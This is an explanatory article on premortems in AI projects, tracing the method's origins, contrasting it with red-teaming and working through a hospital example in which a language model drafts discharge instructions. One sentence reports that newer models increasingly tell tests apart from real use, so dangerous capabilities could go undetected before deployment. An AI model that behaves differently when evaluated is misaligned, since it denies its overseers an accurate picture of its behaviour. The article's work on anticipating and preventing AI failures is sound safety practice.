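# Premortems for AI safety: imagining a failure before deployment in order to prevent it

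## What is a premortem, and why do AI projects use it?

A premortem is an exercise in which a team assumes that its project has already failed, explains why, and revises the plan while it still can. A clinic about to launch an AI assistant that answers patients' messages might write this:

It is March, and we have withdrawn the assistant six months after launch. It had learned from thousands of our past replies, nearly all of them about adults. In January a father asked how much fever medicine to give his two-year-old, and the assistant drafted an answer with the adult dose. A nurse had to approve every draft, but by then she was approving forty an hour. She sent this one, and the child spent two nights in hospital.

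The text is a failure story, a concrete account of a hypothetical failure from its first cause to the harm. After writing it, the clinic can revise its plan, for example by having a pharmacist answer every question about a child.

In a premortem, the leader tells the team at the start of a project to assume that it has failed, and asks what went wrong. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, explained the name by comparison with a medical postmortem, which shows doctors and the family why a patient died but can't help the patient. A premortem happens while the team can still improve the project. Most teams already ask what might go wrong, but they can answer "not much", and someone who likes the plan has little reason to look harder. "Not much" doesn't answer the premortem question, because the team has to explain a failure it has been told to treat as fact.

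Unlike people investigating a real failure, who have logs, witnesses and one chain of events to reconstruct, a premortem team has only what its members know and can imagine. It may write twenty failure stories that cannot all come true, and some of the weaknesses it finds will not be real. That is acceptable as long as the team uses the stories to improve its plan and nobody treats them as forecasts. Revising the plan is therefore part of the exercise. *What Does Success Look Like?*, a 2025 paper on AI-assisted reflection before meetings, includes this step in its definition of a premortem, in which teams imagine the failure, propose causes and make plans to mitigate them.

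### Where the idea came from

The premortem is based on prospective hindsight, which means explaining a future event as if it had already happened. Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington studied it in 1989. According to Collins in *The premortem*, they found that people produced about 30% more reasons for an outcome when they imagined that it had certainly occurred than when they considered that it might. The researchers did not assess how good the reasons were, so the longer lists may have contained more true causes or only more guesses. Klein's article nevertheless credits them with showing a 30% gain in the ability to "correctly identify" reasons, and *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) repeats the claim without the word "correctly".

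A less-noticed result of the 1989 study is that people's explanations were longer and relied more on specific episodes when the researchers presented an outcome as certain. Whether the outcome was set in the past or the future mattered less. If that is right, a premortem works mainly because it states that the project has failed, and imagining oneself in the future adds little. Specific episodes are also easier to act on than general causes such as "insufficient human oversight." If a clinic imagines a nurse approving forty drafts an hour, for example, it can reduce that number.

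Gary Klein, a psychologist known for his work on intuition in high-pressure jobs such as firefighting, turned prospective hindsight into an exercise for teams. His 2007 article in the *Harvard Business Review* is the usual reference, but the practice is older. McDermott (2023) recalls a project kickoff at Klein's company about twenty years earlier, where Klein described a future in which the project had failed and asked the staff why. A Saylor Academy textbook cites a 2000 magazine article and a 2003 book by Klein on premortems, so the idea was probably in print well before 2007.

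Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics for work on how people judge and choose, then helped popularize the exercise. He distrusted expert intuition far more than Klein did, and the two had debated the matter in print, but they agreed about the premortem. Kahneman described it in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). In McKinsey's *Strategic decisions*, a joint interview with Klein, he recalled recommending it at Davos, where the chairman of a large corporation told him it was worth coming to Davos for.

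In the same interview, Kahneman guessed that a premortem on a plan about to be adopted will generally lead people to adjust the plan, not abandon it. He also said that business leaders listen to his ideas with interest but do not want procedures that call their judgment into question, so the premortem is the only one they apply. These remarks suggest that leaders may like the premortem partly because it rarely overturns their decisions. This is a minor fault for most business projects, but it could be a serious one for an AI system that its developers should not release at all.

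### Overconfidence and silence

Klein and Kahneman recommended the premortem as a remedy for two problems. The first is that people are overconfident in their own plans. Kahneman argues that people's confidence depends on how coherent a story they can construct and has little to do with whether the story is valid. In *Bias Blindness and How We Truly Think*, Financial Advisor's extract from his book, he cites research comparing autopsy results with the diagnoses doctors had made while intensive care patients were still alive. Doctors who had been "completely certain" were wrong 40 percent of the time. A project plan is also a coherent story, in which each step leads to the next until the project succeeds. A story of failure that starts from the same plan is just as coherent, which may be why it can weaken people's confidence when a list of abstract risks does not.

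The other problem is that people who doubt the plan stay silent. Kahneman writes that as a team converges on a decision, its members gradually stop voicing doubts in public, and colleagues begin to treat any remaining doubt as a sign of flawed loyalty. Once only supporters are speaking, the group becomes even more overconfident, so an exercise that gets doubters to speak addresses both problems.

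One of Klein's examples concerns software for military planners of air campaigns. A team member who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting pointed out in the premortem that one of the algorithms would not easily fit on certain laptops used in the field. It would take hours to run when users needed quick answers. The algorithm's developers had already built a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The project needed both pieces of information, and team members already had them, but neither had come up in the kickoff meeting.

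The premortem draws out such knowledge because people can impress their colleagues by finding a flaw that nobody else has thought of, whereas in a planning meeting they do it with a good plan. McDermott's memory of the early session supports this. As a new graduate, she felt "pressure to say something insightful" to show that she belonged. The social pressure remained, but it pushed her towards speaking. Klein invented the premortem, and the cases he describes are his own and end well, so they illustrate how the exercise can work but not how often it does.

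### Failure modes, hazards and incidents

Safety work has terms for the parts of a failure, and the clinic's story contains most of those parts. A failure mode is a way that a system, a component or a person's task can go wrong. For example, the assistant can give an adult dose for a child, and the nurse can approve a draft without reading it properly. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm if conditions are bad enough. Here, the hazard is a message with a wrong dose in the father's inbox. Whether it harms the child depends on what the father does next, the medicine and the child's weight.

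An incident is a real event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. If the clinic had really sent the message, and the father had checked with a pharmacist and thrown it away, that would still be an incident. The failure story is imagined, so it is not an incident, however plausible it sounds. Outside medicine, a postmortem is the review that a team holds after a real failure to learn its causes.

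A preventive measure makes a failure less likely, such as routing questions about children to a pharmacist. A weekly audit of sent messages would detect the wrong dose, and a quick phone call to the family would limit the damage, but neither would stop the assistant from drafting a message with the wrong dose.

Writers on AI use these terms differently. The chipmaker NVIDIA applies "hazard" to whole domains of risk, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), which compares techniques for keeping AI safe, defines a failure mode as a condition under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. This definition draws attention to conditions that several safeguards share, which can make them all fail at once. For example, a clinic would gain little from adding a second nurse to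 check the first if both had to read forty drafts an hour.

### Why AI projects have taken it up

Premortems reached AI work through general advice on responsible development. In January 2021 the Montreal AI Ethics Institute recommended premortems and postmortems to a US national commission on AI in *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021), likening premortems to the wargames that defence and intelligence agencies already run. In the 2022 machine-learning guide, teams write down failure modes and work backwards from each. More recently, *InvThink* (2025) used the term for a way of training language models in which the model lists possible harms, their consequences and the constraints they require before it answers a user. This only loosely resembles a project premortem, since it involves no team or project plan.

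AI projects have their own reasons to start from an imagined failure. Programmers of conventional software write rules that a colleague can read, whereas developers of a machine-learning model choose the data and training method that produce its behaviour. Nobody at the clinic wrote a rule that toddlers get adult doses. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that how and why general-purpose models acquire abilities and behave in certain ways is "often difficult to predict, even for developers". The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) warns departments that AI systems change during their lifetime, so there is no "final version" to validate against, and advises them to identify as many scenarios as possible, however unlikely.

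Testing helps, but it covers only some of the ways a system will be used. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) lists failures from contexts that nobody had anticipated before deployment, including face recognition that stopped working properly when people began wearing masks during the pandemic. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) mentions sentiment classifiers that developers built to assess product reviews and others later used to predict suicidal intent. A team could well have imagined someone reusing its classifier for a more serious purpose, but very few teams running a premortem in 2018 would have thought of nearly everyone wearing masks.

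Newer models more often distinguish a test from real use, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before deployment. A premortem can at least start from the assumption that the system passed every test and still failed.

Some harms also cannot be undone after release. For example, a developer that has published a model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies. Government Communications, the UK government's communications arm, built an AI tool called Assist for use across departments. Its *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) gives the difficulty of undoing harm as one reason for describing its method as a premortem. Teams try to anticipate how a failure would happen, rather than reconstructing it afterwards as investigators do with an aircraft's black box. They use invented scenarios because there are few past cases in AI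 to learn from.

Premortems rest on the view that people can foresee part of the need for change while change is still easy, but often fail to for ordinary reasons such as haste, loyalty and optimism. Boyarskaya and colleagues quote a more pessimistic principle from David Collingridge, who wrote on the control of technology: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". If that were always true, a premortem would be useless at the stage when changes are easy to make.

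There is some evidence that those ordinary reasons affect AI researchers too. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required authors to discuss harmful uses of their work and "the consequences of failure". Boyarskaya and colleagues read 35 of the resulting papers. They found some encouraging candour about uncertainty, but some authors treated the statement as a sales pitch or left the ethical responsibility to others. One paper said that its method might fail in extreme circumstances, but that this "will not bring about any negative ethical or societal consequences". The review shows how easily researchers can answer an open question about possible harm with reassurance, though it doesn't show that a premortem would have drawn better answers from them.

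### How it differs from red-teaming

AI developers also search for failures by red-teaming, in which in-house or outside specialists deliberately try to draw harmful outputs from a model before its release. A premortem needs only a plan, not a working model, so the clinic could hold one before it had bought or built an assistant, when changing course would take only a meeting. But if a red team asks the finished assistant about a feverish toddler and gets the adult dose back, it has confirmed a failure that people in the premortem could only suspect.

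Premortems and red-teaming also cover different stages of harm. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), red-teaming exercises end as soon as harmful content appears and leave open whether and how anyone would act on it. In the clinic's story, the wrong dose appears on the screen only halfway through, and no prompt to the model would have revealed the nurse's workload. Government Communications makes the same point with an invented employee, Marco, whose organisation automates all his easy tasks. Those tasks had given him rest, so without them he tires and gets less done, even though the AI works as intended. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) adds that current red-teaming favours risks that are easy to measure, fit regulatory compliance or have caused public controversy. A premortem doesn't have that built-in bias, but it can miss risks its participants don't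 think of.

The failure stories from a premortem can give a red team specific things to try, and the red team's unexpected findings should inform the next round of stories. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticizes NVIDIA because its red-teaming feeds back only risks the company had specified in advance, whereas an open-ended search could find new risks and prompt a fresh analysis of the other risks they affect.

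## How does a failure story become a prevention plan?

McDermott says a team can finish a premortem in under half an hour. *The Pre-Mortem*, a US National Weather Service handout that condenses Klein's 2003 book, allows about an hour. That is enough time to list reasons for the failure and start on the worst of them. A team whose AI system could injure someone needs longer, because it also has to trace causes, choose preventive measures and agree who will act on them. Collins notes that the academic literature on premortems is thin, so most advice on how to do this comes from practitioners' experience.

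In an invented example, a hospital discharges 400 patients a day, and its nurses write instructions telling each one which medicines to take at home. The hospital plans to have a language model draft these instructions from each patient's record. A nurse will read each draft, correct it if necessary and approve it.

The plan is reasonable. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, tested a similar tool on 50 past cases from a hospital in Seoul. Six physicians took a median of 69.5 seconds to write a discharge note unaided and 32 seconds to edit the model's draft. Other physicians, who did not know how each note had been written, rated the unedited drafts as more complete and more correct than the notes the six had written alone. A team that has read this study will probably expect its own project to go well.

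### Announcing the failure

The leader first briefs the team on the plan, because otherwise people write about different plans, or about AI in general. The hospital invites a ward nurse, a pharmacist, a doctor, an engineer and the quality manager who reports to the hospital's board. The project manager explains how the system will work and what would count as success. The project would succeed if nurses spent half as long on instructions and if the edit rate (the share of drafts that nurses change before approving them) fell as the model improved.

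A complicated system may need more than one session. *Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System* (Bettin, Steelman and colleagues, 2022) describes two back-to-back sessions on the team's own project, which lends tablets to people in rural areas so that tutors can teach them computer skills by video. One session covered the video lesson and the other covered borrowing and returning the tablet. Thinking separately about borrowing made the team realize that it had only worked with librarians who were already keen on the programme, and that others might make the tablet sound difficult to use. In an hour and a half, the six team members listed 30 failures and 33 solutions. By their count, 15 of the solutions were new to everyone.

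The leader then announces that the project has failed. In the NWS version, the leader looks into a crystal ball and sees "a complete, total, embarrassing disaster", but the ball doesn't show the reason. Leaving out the reason is important because if the hospital's project manager says that the model got a dose wrong, everyone will write about the model. It would be better to say that it is next December, a patient has come to serious harm after following the hospital's instructions, and the hospital has switched the system off. MITRE's *Premortem Canvas* (2018), a worksheet from a US non-profit that does research for the government, also has teams describe the failure in vivid detail before they list any causes.

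Simply asking for comments on a plan often fails to bring out people's doubts. Klein demonstrated why in a class that McDermott attended in 2022. He gave participants time to read the agenda and asked for questions or comments, but nobody spoke. When he then asked who had silently questioned the agenda, hands went up all over the room. McDermott had noticed oddities too, but had assumed that Klein must have a reason for them. Speaking up is riskier for a nurse whose manager wrote the plan than it was for the people in that class, who had little to lose.

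### Writing alone, then reading aloud

Everyone now spends two or three minutes silently writing down reasons for the failure. If the team talked first, the first speaker would set the subject, and junior members could wait to see what their seniors thought. Klein especially asks for reasons that people would normally withhold for fear of being impolite. In a premortem at one very large company, an executive wrote that a billion-dollar sustainability project had failed because interest waned when the chief executive retired. Another blamed a change in a government agency's policy, which had weakened the business case. An engineering review would probably have found neither problem.

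People often give vague reasons at this stage. McDermott tells facilitators to push them beyond answers such as "budget, time, or management", and on an AI project the equivalents are "hallucination", "bias" and "human error". It can help to give people a sentence to finish. In *How to Run a Premortem*, Ruettimann has them write "This failed because…" at the top of the page. If the hospital's pharmacist writes "poor data", she should keep going until she has a reason a colleague could check, such as "doctors change doses on the ward, and nobody updates the medication list."

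Next, team members take turns reading out one reason each until nobody has a new one. This stops a confident speaker from using up the session. The facilitator writes every reason where all can see it, and nobody argues, because a nurse who hears colleagues dismiss her first reason may decide not to read her second. The Uncertainty Project's online guide, *Pre-Mortem*, rules out all objections during the reading.

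A leader can spoil the exercise by giving an opinion before the writing starts. Once everyone has finished writing, the leader can read first without influencing what is on their lists. Klein starts the reading with the project manager. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters*, the leader of an aviation software project also read first, to show the team that the meeting was about honest disclosure. The leader's reason for the failure should be an uncomfortable one. The hospital's project manager might read out, "I promised the board a launch date before anyone had checked the medication data."

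Bettin and colleagues asked for a show of hands after each reason to see who else had written it. The count shows how many people share a worry, but it is a poor guide to which worries matter. On Klein's air-campaign project, only one team member raised the problem of the slow laptops, which he thought could make the whole project impractical. He would have lost a vote, but after he spoke, the team adopted the developers' shortcut. In another of Klein's cases, a senior executive realized a research team would not have time to prepare its business case before a corporate review. Nobody had mentioned time in a 90-minute kickoff meeting, and the project manager quickly changed the schedule.

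### From reasons to causes

Those two problems were easy to fix once someone had mentioned them. An accident with an AI system usually has several causes, and the reasons on the board may be pieces of the same story. After a few rounds, the hospital's board reads:

- The model invented a medicine.
- The draft left out a follow-up appointment.
- The medication list was out of date.
- Nurses approved drafts without reading them.
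- Patients misunderstood the instructions.
- Managers thought the system was improving when it wasn't.

The team groups these by where they arise: in the information the model receives, in the draft, in the nurse's check, at the patient's home, or in the way the hospital manages the system. Grouping merges duplicates and shows where nobody has looked yet. It also helps keep the team from exploring one cause in detail before considering the others. Dellanna, a management adviser, illustrates this mistake in *The Birthday Cake Exercise for Premortems* (2026). He asked workshop participants what could have gone wrong with a cake for his mother's party. Someone suggested an allergic reaction, and the group narrowed the problem before anyone thought of bad refrigeration or expired ingredients. It would have done better to start with all the ways a cake can make someone ill.

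An AI team can easily spend its whole premortem on invented facts, the best-known failing of language models, even when omissions are more common. When Song and colleagues audited their 50 drafts, they found six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. The omissions may not have been serious, since physicians writing unaided left out the same items more often than not.

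The team then picks a serious outcome and works backwards from it, asking at each point what allowed it to happen, until it reaches things that somebody at the hospital can change. MITRE's worksheet has useful prompts for this, including "What incorrect assumptions did we make?" Engineers have more systematic methods, such as STPA, which searches for instructions and decisions that become unsafe in some context. The hospital's team uses a whiteboard and arrives at this story:

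A 78-year-old woman comes into hospital dizzy, and a doctor halves her blood-pressure medicine from 10 mg a day to 5 mg. The medication list still shows 10 mg, because a clerk typed it in when she arrived and ward prescriptions do not update it. The model copies the old dose into her instructions. The nurse has approved hundreds of good drafts, and she approves this one in a few seconds. At home the woman takes twice the dose she should, faints on the stairs and breaks her hip. A month earlier, managers had taken a falling edit rate as proof that the drafts were getting better, and cut nurses' time for checking them.

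All three causes are plausible. Out-of-date lists are an old problem in hospitals. *REAMINAS* examined the medication lists that an emergency department compiles at admission and found that many discrepancies remained in the discharge letter, some involving high-risk drugs. In *Following the (e-)Medication List From Pre-Admission to After Discharge at Norwegian Hospitals*, a nursing-home doctor describes patients who returned to hospital, where staff used the list from an earlier stay and restarted drugs the patients had tolerated poorly.

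There is also some evidence that approval becomes a reflex. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital. The 56 who regularly used AI to write clinical documents said they checked about 70% of its output line by line, although 64% had come across an error that could have affected a patient. Those who trusted the tools more tended to check less, but the correlation was modest, and a survey cannot show whether trust was the cause.

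Careless reading is only part of the problem. The nurse in the story sees the draft next to the medication list on her screen, and the two agree because the model copied one from the other. She could read every line and still approve the mistake. To find it, she would have to open the ward's prescriptions in a different program, which takes time she no longer has. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "oversight asymmetry" for this situation, in which a hospital makes someone responsible for checking an AI's output without giving them the knowledge, time or authority to do it well. The idea came from online discussions among health workers, not from watching an AI system in use, but knowledge, time and authority make a good checklist for any failure story that includes a human reviewer.

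The managers' mistake is the easiest to overlook because the figures they relied on were correct. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that researchers commonly use the amount of editing to assess AI-drafted replies to patients. That measure combines very different changes. According to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, clinicians correct medication doses, but they also turn long paragraphs into bullet points. A clinician's acceptance of a draft doesn't mean it is right, either. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) describes an automated checker that found 0.27 errors per draft in the drafts clinicians had used and 0.69 in those they had discarded. The clinicians were choosing the better drafts, but some subtle errors, such as failing to say that a patient needed more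 urgent care, were more common in the drafts they used.

MITRE's *Premortem Tool* (2018) suggests also asking whether the project would have avoided the failure if it had met its goals. The hospital in the story met both of its goals, as nurses spent less time on instructions and the edit rate fell, but the failure still happened. The team therefore needs to change its definition of success as well as its safeguards.

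Without tracing the causes, the team would probably have chosen the wrong measure. The model copied the list correctly, but "The AI told a patient to take a double dose" sounds like a fault in the model, and the obvious response is to buy a more accurate one. The hospital would have paid for a better model that copied the same list, and still sent the woman home with the old dose.

### Counting the patients

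Some simple arithmetic helps the team compare the causes. Suppose that 0.5% of drafts contain a wrong dose. With 400 discharges a day, that is 2 wrong drafts a day, or 730 a year. The number that reach patients depends on the share that nurses catch:

wrong instructions reaching patients = wrong drafts × (1 − share caught)

If nurses catch 90% of the errors, 73 wrong instructions a year reach patients. If they catch 60%, 292 do. If out-of-date lists cause half of the errors, and the hospital blocks the model from drafting until the list is up to date, the model produces 365 wrong drafts a year, and 146 of them reach patients at the 60% catch rate.

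| Situation | Wrong drafts a year | Share nurses catch | Dose corrections a day | Wrong instructions reaching patients a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses check carefully | 730 | 90% | 1.8 | 73 |
| Approval becomes a reflex | 730 | 60% | 1.2 | 292 |
| Reflex approval, with out-of-date lists blocked | 365 | 60% | 0.6 | 146 |
| Careful checking, with out-of-date lists blocked | 365 | 90% | 0.9 | 37 |

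The column of dose corrections shows why the managers were mistaken. When approval becomes a reflex, nurses make a third fewer corrections and four times as many wrong instructions reach patients. When the hospital then blocks out-of-date lists, corrections fall again, but the number of wrong instructions halves. A manager who sees only that corrections are falling can't tell which of these has happened.

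The catch rates are invented but not extreme. *For the record*, a review of speech-recognition tools in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a fall of nearly 90%. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes less careful checking, in an experiment where 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers rated 45.5% of the mammograms correctly, down from 82.3%, and inexperienced readers rated 19.8% correctly, down from 79.7%. Reading a mammogram is harder than comparing two doses, so these figures don't carry over directly to nurses, but they suggest that 60% is not a worst case.

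In the table, careful checking alone lets fewer wrong instructions reach patients (73) than the block alone (146). But careful checking may be less reliable on a night shift with two nurses off sick, while the block works equally well then. The block may also stop more errors than the table shows, because nurses are especially likely to miss an error when the draft and the list agree. Suppose they catch 40% of the errors that come from out-of-date lists and 80% of the others. The average is still 60%, and 292 wrong instructions still reach patients, but 219 of them now come from out-of-date lists, so blocking those lists would leave 73.

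Few teams will have figures this good before launch, and most rank causes more roughly. Mira Education's *Planning a Pre-Mortem Exercise* (2026) gives high priority to problems that are both likely and serious. Engineers who use FMEA score each failure mode numerically. Ranking keeps a team from spending its effort on the most vivid story. But a rule that requires a problem to be likely can give low priority to a rare one that would kill someone, so the team should look at the most severe outcomes separately. The NWS handout recommends dealing with the two or three greatest concerns right away and holding another meeting for the rest.

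### Choosing measures

For each cause, the hospital chooses one measure that prevents the failure, one that detects it and one that limits the damage. Any single safeguard can fail, so it is better to test the safeguards before patients depend on them. The hospital also gives each cause an owner and agrees in advance on a warning sign that triggers a set response.

| Cause | Prevent | Detect | Limit the damage | Owner | Warning sign and response |
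|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date medication list | Block drafting until the list matches current prescriptions | Pharmacist checks the instructions of patients whose doses changed | Phone patients on high-risk drugs the next day | Head of pharmacy | Two wrong doses in a week: the ward goes back to writing its own instructions |
| Reflex approval | Nurse types in each changed dose from the prescription before approving | Add 20 drafts with known errors to each month's work | Ask patients to ring if a dose differs from the one they took on the ward | Chief nurse | Nurses catch fewer than 16 of the 20: give each nurse fewer drafts and test again within a week |
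| Misread edit rate | Report the catch rate to managers instead | Compare the edit rate with the catch rate every month | Use the system on two wards only until the catch rate has held for three months | Quality manager | Both rates fall together: restore the time for checking |

Good detection is harder to design than it looks. The hospital's first idea was for a pharmacist to read 50 randomly chosen approved instructions a week. But even when nurses catch only 60% of errors, just 0.2% of approved instructions are wrong, so the pharmacist would find about one error every ten weeks. By then, more than fifty patients would have gone home with a wrong dose. Checking only patients whose doses changed makes each check far more likely to find an error.

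The drafts with known errors measure the catch rate directly, but the software must stop them from ever reaching a patient. The threshold of 16 balances the risk of a false alarm against the risk of missing a real problem. If nurses really catch 90% of errors, they will still fall below 16 by chance in about one month in 23. If they catch only 60%, they will fall below it about 95% of the time.

An owner must have the power to carry out the response. The engineer who built the system could watch the catch rate, but she would need the chief nurse to reduce the number of drafts a nurse has to read. For the misread edit rate, the team chose the quality manager over the project manager, who would have had to report bad news about his own project.

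The team should also run a short premortem on its most important measures. Dellanna lists skipping this as another common mistake. In his example, someone orders a cake from a specialist allergy-friendly bakery, but a guest cuts it with a contaminated knife. The hospital's team imagines that the block is in place but a patient has still taken a double dose. The nurse suggests that staff clicked "list checked" without checking, because the patient's transport was waiting. The pharmacist raises a possibility unrelated to AI, that the instructions correctly said one tablet a day but the patient still had a box of the old 10 mg tablets at home. The team decides that only a pharmacist can clear the block, and that the instructions must state the strength of each tablet and tell patients to return old boxes.

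### Deciding whether to go ahead

At the end, someone with authority over the plan decides whether to proceed with it, change it, delay it or drop it. If Kahneman is right that premortems usually lead people to adjust a plan, a team has to deliberately keep the other options open. The website Farnam Street advises starting over if the exercise uncovers obstacles nobody can overcome. Product on Purpose's *Premortem* (2026), part of a catalogue of reasoning methods for AI assistants, recommends setting a stopping criterion for each major cause of failure before the money already spent and the project's momentum distort people's judgment.

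The hospital sets two such criteria. It will not launch unless the prescribing system can supply current doses, because the block cannot work without them. After launch, it will switch the system off if nurses fail the monthly test twice in a row. It then approves a trial on two wards that together handle 40 of the 400 daily discharges. If catch rates are as low as in the second row of the table, about 29 wrong instructions a year will reach patients in the trial, compared with 292 if the whole hospital used the system.

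Many premortems fail at this stage because the team has an interesting discussion and then carries on with the project as before. Product on Purpose calls a premortem "theater" if nobody acts on its measures. One way to check is to compare the plan before and after the session. If every date, budget and specification is the same, the session has produced only a list. In Klein's 2007 procedure, the project manager reviews the list afterwards and strengthens the plan. That may be enough for an ordinary business project, but where patients could be hurt, it gives too much discretion to the person with the most reason to keep to the schedule. McDermott's sessions spread the responsibility by giving everyone two minutes to answer the question "What can I do to reduce chance of a fiasco?" The hospital's engineer might write that she will find out this week whether the prescribing system can supply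 current doses.

The team keeps a written record of the stories, the measures and the reasons for its decision. The Uncertainty Project recommends storing this record with the decision, because after a failure people tend to think the failure was obvious all along. The team also sets a date to review the list. The NWS handout suggests every three or four months, and the hospital will review it sooner if there is a new version of the model, a new ward or a cut in staffing. If the block is working by then, out-of-date lists will no longer be the most likely cause of a patient taking a double dose, and the team has to work out what the most likely cause is now.

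## Do premortems work in experiments?

Experiments show fairly consistently that a premortem lowers people's confidence in a plan. It is less clear that it helps them find the plan's real weaknesses, and nobody has shown that it makes projects fail less often. A premortem can easily have one of these effects without the others. The hospital's team, for example, could list many problems that would never hurt a patient, become less confident in the plan, and still not fix the dangerous discharge instructions.

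### More reasons, and the 30% claim

The best-known figure about premortems, a 30% increase in the number of reasons people give, comes from a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington that did not include a premortem. They counted the reasons people gave for imagined events but did not judge their quality. They could not have marked any reason as correct, because an imagined event has no real causes to compare it with.

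Klein cited no other research when he turned this into a gain in "correctly" identifying reasons. Other writers then repeated the claim with small changes. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), a guide for contractors at US Department of Energy sites, says "studies" show that people identify risks up to 30% better, but its source is Klein's article. *A Human-Centered Approach to Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) repeated the claim to AI developers and kept the word "correctly". *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* reuses most of that passage without the word, but "identify" still implies that the reasons are correct.

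The 1989 result is compatible with people finding many more real weaknesses or no new ones. Suppose someone lists ten reasons why a project might fail, and four of them are real weaknesses. A 30% gain adds three more reasons. If all three are real, the person has found 75% more weaknesses than before. If all three are wrong, the person has found no new weaknesses, and the share of the list worth acting on has fallen from 40% to 31%.

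It is also unclear whether a premortem produces more reasons a plan might fail than other ways of finding problems. Madeline Peabody compared it with a worst-case scenario exercise in her 2017 master's research at Michigan Technological University. When 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions. When 82 people evaluated a complex plan that was new to them, some alone and some in groups, those doing a premortem gave more reasons. Perhaps the method helps most when people haven't already thought hard about a plan. If so, it would be less useful for teams reviewing their own work, which is its intended use, but the two experiments differed in other ways too.

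In both experiments, different methods also produced different kinds of reasons, so a team with a spare half hour might learn more by trying a second method than by continuing with the first.

### Better reasons

*How to catch a black swan* (Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, 2016) came closest to testing whether a premortem produces good reasons. A "black swan" here is a rare, hard-to-predict event that could be catastrophic. According to Collins, the researchers recruited 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, randomly assigned them to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Every team then received the same plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact, and had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes.

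A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The panel rated each risk for creativity and plausibility, and counted it as a "quality" risk only if it scored above 70 on both, so a team couldn't do well by listing wild ideas or obvious ones. The premortem teams found significantly more quality risks and proposed more effective changes to the plan.

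The scenario was based on a real project, so the panel could also compare each team's list with the serious unforeseen problems that the original project ran into. The premortem teams were better at finding these too. This result is much closer to "correctly identifying reasons" than anything in the 1989 experiment, so it is the better one to cite as evidence for premortems.

This is still one experiment with one plan. The 101 participants worked in teams of four to six, which makes 17 to 25 teams, or roughly ten for each method, so one or two unusually good teams could have affected the result. Gallop's dissertation, also called *How to Catch a Black Swan*, reports that the premortem was superior in "three of the hypothesis tests", which implies that it wasn't superior in the others.

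Brainstorming is also a fairly weak baseline. Research going back decades has found that people brainstorming in a group produce fewer unique ideas than the same number of people working alone. If the premortem teams followed Klein's procedure, they began by writing alone, and that may have helped them as much as assuming that the project had failed. A third set of teams, writing silently about what might go wrong without assuming failure, would have helped distinguish the two effects.

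The torpedo's problems also weren't new by the time of the experiment. They had surprised the original planners, but an engineer in 2016 could have known of similar failures. The experiment therefore shows that premortems can help people recall and apply what they know about rare failures, but not that premortems help people foresee a kind of failure that has never happened.

Records from real projects give some idea of how much a premortem misses. EFCOG analysed 39 premortems at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear facility in South Carolina. Each took about three hours and identified 32 risks on average. Of the 425 risks in the projects' formal risk registers, 313 (74%) came from premortems. The other 112 came from later reviews, in which staff went through a project's activities one by one, often using lists of topics as prompts.

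The 74% overstates how well the premortem did, because it came first and got credit for every obvious risk. EFCOG also says that other methods yield only a fraction as many risks in the same time, but gives no figures for them. The risks the premortems missed are more informative. Staff had graded 19% of the premortem risks as high or as force majeure (a major event outside anyone's control), and EFCOG found a similar mix of grades among the risks from later reviews. If the proportion was the same, the premortems had missed about twenty serious risks.

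Bettin and colleagues liked their premortem and found many new solutions with it, but they warn that the method does not guarantee completeness. Where the hazards are high, they say it should complement more deliberate methods rather than replace them.

### Lower confidence

Three years after his article appeared, Klein helped test the premortem itself. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) gave 178 people a university's plan for handling an H1N1 flu epidemic. Some critiqued the plan, some listed its pros and cons, some listed only its cons, some did a premortem, and a control group did none of these. Participants rated their confidence in the plan several times.

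The premortem lowered confidence more than any of the other methods. According to Collins, the drop was about twice as large as from listing pros and cons, or cons alone. The cons-only group also looked for flaws, but only the premortem group had been told to treat the failure as a fact. This suggests that assuming failure has an effect beyond that of concentrating on a plan's weaknesses.

After this, the participants proposed solutions, and confidence rose most in the premortem group. Some increase was reasonable, since a better plan deserves more confidence, but nobody had tried out the solutions. The hospital's team will probably feel much better when it decides to block drafting from out-of-date medication lists, even though nobody has built the block yet. The leader shouldn't take that relief as a sign that the system is safe to launch.

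Few people seem to have noticed the experiment at first. *Joy Leads to Overconfidence, and a Simple Countermeasure* (2015) discusses the premortem as a possible remedy for overconfidence, but its authors could not find empirical evidence for it.

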